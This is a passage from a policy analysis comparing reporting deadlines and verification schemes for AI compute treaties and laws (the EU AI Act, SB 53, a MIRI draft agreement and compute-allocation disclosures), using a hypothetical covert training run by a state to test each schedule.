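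Usage is different because a chip can switch from inference to training within minutes. Even a five-day notice would be too slow. In five days, Arcadia's 100,000 H100-equivalents provide 12 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs 6.9 million. There would also be far too many notices. If each chip changed its task once an hour, Arcadia would have to send the treaty body 2.4 million notices a day, while New START's two parties together sent about 2,000 a year.

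Bombers are the closest parallel to this problem, because a ground crew can load one in hours. New START counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried, partly because neither side kept nuclear weapons on board from day to day and an actual count would have been zero. A compute treaty could similarly assume that chips at small sites are always being used for training. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 289 days to reach Arcadia's ceiling, so a yearly usage report and a prompt notice of any new chips might be enough. The assumption would be useless for Arcadia as a whole, which could reach the ceiling in three days and so would always appear to be in violation.

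Large sites need a record of what the chips did, and the better comparison for this is the warheads inside missiles. Satellites could not detect the warheads, so the treaty relied on a declared figure and an inspector who chose which missile to open. For chips, the declared figures would be logs that the operator commits to every day, and the inspector would choose which hours to open. A compute treaty could also borrow the CWC's pairing of plans and results for scheduled work. Arcadia would declare its expected training hours for the coming quarter, then explain any large difference in its usage declaration. Arcadia would lose some secrecy, because the treaty body would learn about a large run before it began.

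## Reporting deadlines in AI law and treaty proposals

Legislators and regulators have already set deadlines for companies to report large training runs. These domestic deadlines also limit how promptly a government could report to its treaty partners. The rules use compute thresholds partly because a company can measure compute early in development and outsiders can verify it, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes, citing work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler.

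### Three sets of rules for companies

| Rule | Status | What starts the clock | Deadline | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | In force since August 2025 | Training passes 10^25 FLOP, or the company learns that it will | Two weeks | Forward for a planned run, otherwise back |
| US Commerce Department proposal of 2024 | Never adopted | The end of a quarter | 15 days | Back over current activity and forward six months |
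| California's SB 53, risk summaries | In force since January 2026 | The previous summary | Three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Back |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Back |

The EU deadline is the closest to a treaty notice. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". As the Act's recitals point out, companies allocate chips well before a large run, so they normally know the approximate total in advance. A company that commits on 1 December to a run starting on 1 January should therefore notify the Commission by 15 December. But if it claims that it expected to stay below the threshold, the two-week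 period begins only when training passes 10^25 FLOP. The modified Code 3.1 in nuclear safeguards, which requires notice once a state decides to build a plant, has the same weakness. The AI Act also exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, which is where a government would probably put a covert run.

The Commerce Department's proposal would have required quarterly reports, due by the 15th of January, April, July and October. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months, and any computing cluster above a threshold equal to about 100,000 H100s. A run planned six months ahead would therefore have appeared in two reports before it started. After each report, the department would have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal was based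 on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

SB 53 uses compute only to decide who must report. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries don't have to include how many chips a company has or the dates of its training runs. The state's governor had vetoed a broader bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

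Neither law in force requires a company to account regularly for all its chip-hours. A government that relied on these laws could learn that a large model exists, but it could not fill in a usage declaration like Arcadia's.

### The deadlines in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, which also produced Scher and Thiergart's work. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Arcadia's ceiling, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval.

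| Subject | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP | Report before it starts; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Changes to an approved run, within limits agreed beforehand | Report when made |
| Register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days after entry into force, then at least every 90 days |
| Planned chip transfer | 14 days' notice, and approval |
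| Emergency chip transfer | As soon as practicable |
| Access after a call for a challenge inspection | 24 hours, with at most 20 such inspections a year in one country |
| Reply to another state's concern | Acknowledge within 36 hours, clarify within 5 days |
| Urgent change to a threshold by the head of the technical body | Lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it |
| Public explanation of a forcible measure against a violator | At the start, or as soon as security permits |
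| Review conference | Every three years |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice |

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. They set the five-day limit by halving the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days, because AI advances quickly. They do not base the 90-day interval on how long a violation would take.

They assume that an H100 performs almost 10^15 useful operations per second, about two and a half times the speed assumed for Arcadia, because the H100s would use a less precise number format. At that speed, 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents would reach the 10^24 ceiling in 12 days, and 130 would reach it in 90 days. A state could therefore buy a few hundred chips after one update and finish a forbidden run before the next.

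The register covers only chip holdings. For usage, the draft requires continuous verification at every declared site, by inspectors, cameras, power measurements or devices on the chips. If that worked, it would expose a run at those sites without a usage declaration, and the 90-day register would mainly help inspectors find missing chips.

This system does not cover clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues chose this size limit partly because such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But it would need only 73 days to reach the lower limit on further training of an existing model. More frequent updates to the register would not reveal a violation of that limit, because the cluster would not be registered.

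The first register would also have gaps. Article V gives states 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but an appendix allows longer to find them all. Authorities would secure clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, then spend two years on the rest. An omission of 50 chips from the first register would therefore be weak evidence of cheating. An alternative in the commentary staggers the legal deadlines too, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 and another 30 days for those above 10,000.

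A more serious weakness of the 24-hour access rule is that a challenge inspection requires consensus in the governing council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the deadline for access would then never start. Both countries would still have inspectors at declared sites and their own intelligence services, but a veto could prevent inspection of places that neither the inspectors nor the intelligence services can reach.

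*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections. It has the same 120-day, 90-day and 14-day deadlines for chips but different rules for training runs. A state may start a planned run if the treaty's agency does not respond to its report within 30 days, though the agency can extend this period repeatedly. The agency keeps these reports confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the coalition draft's technical body passes them to the United States and China.

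Few governments would accept all this at once, and Scher and colleagues also outline steps towards it. In an early stage, the two countries would exchange confidential disclosures once a year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware used and the location and capacity of data centres. They would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments. A yearly exchange could build a baseline for later registers, but each country would need the advance notices to learn about a training run early enough to respond.

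### Disclosures of how a company uses its chips

Two November 2026 proposals would start with companies instead. Lifland (2026) wrote *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wants frontier companies to slow the arrival of more capable AI, an approach he calls pacing. As a first step, they would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors would check the reports.

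In Lifland's account, an auditor would need to confirm both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no compute elsewhere. He argues that almost every restriction depends on the second check, even one that never mentions compute. For example, a rule that every large run needs prior approval does little if the company can train on chips that nobody monitors.

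Under the reporting process in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type, time window and owner. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it would include the model's name, the amount of text processed and, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, a transcript. The company would then express its different chips in a common unit, estimate idle capacity and sort the jobs into categories, partly by hand and partly with AI.

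The company then publishes the result, for example every two weeks. In a hypothetical disclosure by a company that is not pacing, 64 percent of compute goes to research to make AI more capable, 21 percent to customers (including 2 percentage points whose output feeds back into training), 4 percent to other research, and 4 percent to safeguards, while 7 percent is idle. With pacing, capability research falls to 20 percent and the customer share rises to 51 percent.

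The disclosure also contains:

- the method behind the figures and the audit
- the conversion ratios between chips
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate
- descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not advance capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute

The random draw makes it risky for a company to hide a large run under other research. If the run used 10 percent of the company's chips, that category would grow from 4 percent to 14 percent, and the sample would almost certainly include the run. The company writes the descriptions, however, so the auditor still has to compare them with the logs.

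Dean and Larsen want the disclosure made through a channel with penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, because the law forbids large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with that framework. Later, the figures could move into financial disclosures or be required by a dedicated regulation. They concede that executives may still lie, that staff may deceive their leadership, and that a company can mislead without lying by classifying work generously or using outside compute. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown under strong pressure to cheat. They claim that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, though nobody has tested that figure on a company trying to hide something.

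### From companies to states

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that American pacing become international as early as feasible. A treaty could use the same logs and categories, but the incentives would differ. A chief executive may fear a lawsuit over a false disclosure, whereas officials who hide a run on their government's orders can expect its protection. Other states would have to impose the penalty. They would also have to provide the auditor, since rivals would not trust one that answered only to the government it was checking.

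Hidden compute is also harder to find under a treaty than in a company audit. A company's auditor can ask for sales records and cloud contracts, and a domestic court can enforce the request. A treaty body has to account for every company in the country, plus military and intelligence clusters, without a court to enforce its requests.

The categories would also need to change. Dean and Larsen put experiments and the training of more capable models under the same heading. If Arcadia moved 10,000 chips from experiments to a forbidden training run, the published percentages would not change. A shared heading suits a cap on total research, but a treaty that limits individual runs needs a separate entry for each large run, at least in the version that the treaty body receives.

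A 6 percent error is also large for a state. If it means that 6,000 of Arcadia's 100,000 chips could be used for something other than what Arcadia claims, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 48 days. Audits with that error would probably detect a 29-day run on 10,000 chips but miss a slower one.

### Declaring a run before it starts

Daley's article in War on the Rocks examines a narrower bargain, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold in advance but would not have to limit what they train. Any undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Both sides would agree beforehand on what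 counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

He sets no notice period, and he aims to warn each side of what the other is building. This is easier to achieve than a ban, because the other side learns something useful even from a notice that arrives on the first day of a training run.

### One covert run under every schedule

Suppose a covert run on 10,000 H100-equivalents starts on 1 January and passes 10^25 FLOP as it ends on 29 January. With ten times the chips, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in the same 29 days, so the dates also apply to the American thresholds. Assume the last regular report or register update was correct up to 31 December. The table gives the first date on which a report is missing or false, and the first opportunity to check it.

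| Schedule | First missing or false report | First opportunity to check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 December if the company committed to the run on 1 December; 12 February if it claims that it did not know | When the Commission becomes suspicious; no routine date |
| US proposal of 2024 | 15 October if the plan already existed; otherwise 15 January | 14 February, if the department sends questions on 15 January |
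| SB 53 | None about the run itself; a risk summary by 31 March if the company uses the model internally | No routine check |
| MIRI draft, declared site | 1 January | 1 January, by resident inspectors |
| MIRI draft, hidden site | 18 December if the chips move there on 1 January; 31 December if they are already there | 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection |
| Dean and Larsen | The disclosure for 1–14 January | During the audit, before publication |
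| Daley's agreement | 1 January at the latest | When the secretariat compares records; no set interval |

Under most of the schedules, a required report is missing or false before the run is halfway through, but finding this out takes longer. Only the two schedules that put an inspector or auditor in regular contact with the chips or logs offer a routine chance to notice before 29 January.

Under fortnightly disclosure, the first period ends on 14 January, 15 days before the run finishes. The published document has to describe the audit and its unresolved discrepancies, so the auditor must finish before publication. If the figures take three days to deliver and four to analyse, as assumed earlier for a fortnightly declaration, the disclosure would expose the run on 21 January. If the audit took three weeks, the disclosure would expose the run on 4 February at the earliest, after the run has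 finished. Dean and Larsen's two-week suggestion is therefore incomplete as a treaty deadline without a limit on how long the audit can take.

MIRI's timetable could still be fast enough for a hidden site. If a partner raised its concern on 10 January, Arcadia would have to clarify by 15 January. If the council then acted immediately, inspectors could be inside on 16 January, 13 days before the end. But somebody would first have to name the site, and the council has no deadline for its decision.

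A much shorter interval would expose a contradiction sooner. The forum post *publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety* proposes daily public disclosure, arguing that the first company to build general AI would spend as much compute as it could, as quickly and secretly as possible. With daily disclosure, the first false figure would appear on about 2 January, but it would be just as hard to disprove as a fortnightly one.

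### What advance notice adds

A duty to announce training runs in advance makes a violation easier to prove. Suppose inspectors at a declared site find 10,000 chips training together on 2 January. Without the duty, Arcadia can promise to stop before 10^25 FLOP, and nobody can show otherwise until the end of the month. With it, the inspectors only have to check whether Arcadia gave notice. If Arcadia's 30-day rule applied and no notice had arrived by 2 December, the run broke the treaty when it started, whatever its final size. The duty has to apply from a threshold well below the ceiling, as MIRI's does, or Arcadia will claim that it planned a smaller run.

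Advance notice also helps honest states. The verifier can place inspectors and install meters before the run begins. When a data centre's power use rises suddenly, the verifier can match the rise to a run it already knows about, so it has fewer unexplained signals to investigate.

But a missing notice is invisible, unlike a missing quarterly declaration. If Arcadia starts four large runs a year, it has nothing to announce for most of the year, so its silence on 2 December looks the same as on any other day. A treaty could partly fix this by requiring each regular declaration to list the state's large runs and confirm that there were no others, much like the "nothing to declare" line in nuclear safeguards.

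Notice also does not stop a state from exceeding what it announced. Arcadia could get permission for a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips, which should take 26 days, and let it continue for three more days. Only monitoring during the run or a prompt report at its end would reveal the overrun. Arcadia could also rent chips in a third country, and Daley accepts that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

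### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

Approving runs one by one could be a lot of work for inspectors. The MIRI draft requires inspectors from two governments to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions, a run of that size takes about 2,800 chip-hours, which would cost about $8,400 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. If Arcadia used only 1 percent of its yearly chip-hours on runs of this size, it would need more than 3,000 approvals a year.

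Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would burden industry and forgo useful AI. They answer that a less restrictive plan would not prevent a catastrophe they consider likely, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these losses. This will convince only readers who share their estimate of the danger. To ease the burden, they would let owners keep their chips, and the technical body could presume approval for safe uses such as medical technology. They also note that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. The annotated treaty's approval by silence would also save the agency effort, but an overloaded agency might let runs through without examining them.

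Companies and governments may also object that advance notice reveals a run to rivals too early. The MIRI draft's report includes the training code and data. The technical body could review these on site, with a log of who saw them, and inspectors could not remove storage devices. These rules protect the data, but the other superpower would still learn that the run was coming. Keeping the notice inside the agency, as the annotated treaty does, addresses the objection better if states trust the agency's staff.

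Lifland would prefer public disclosures but does not consider them essential, so a company could show its figures only to auditors. These proposals protect information by restricting access or publishing only percentages, and none relies on a deliberate delay.

Frequent reports also create more chances for an honest mistake to look like cheating. If each declaration has a 5 percent chance of containing a discrepancy that Arcadia cannot immediately explain, the chance of at least one such discrepancy in a year is 19 percent with four declarations and 74 percent with 26. Dean and Larsen would publish the expected error and any unresolved discrepancies, so that readers do not mistake the figures for exact ones. Under the MIRI draft, the accused state has five days to explain, and force is a last resort, except in an emergency.

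Better measurement would reduce false alarms, but governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley cites the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.
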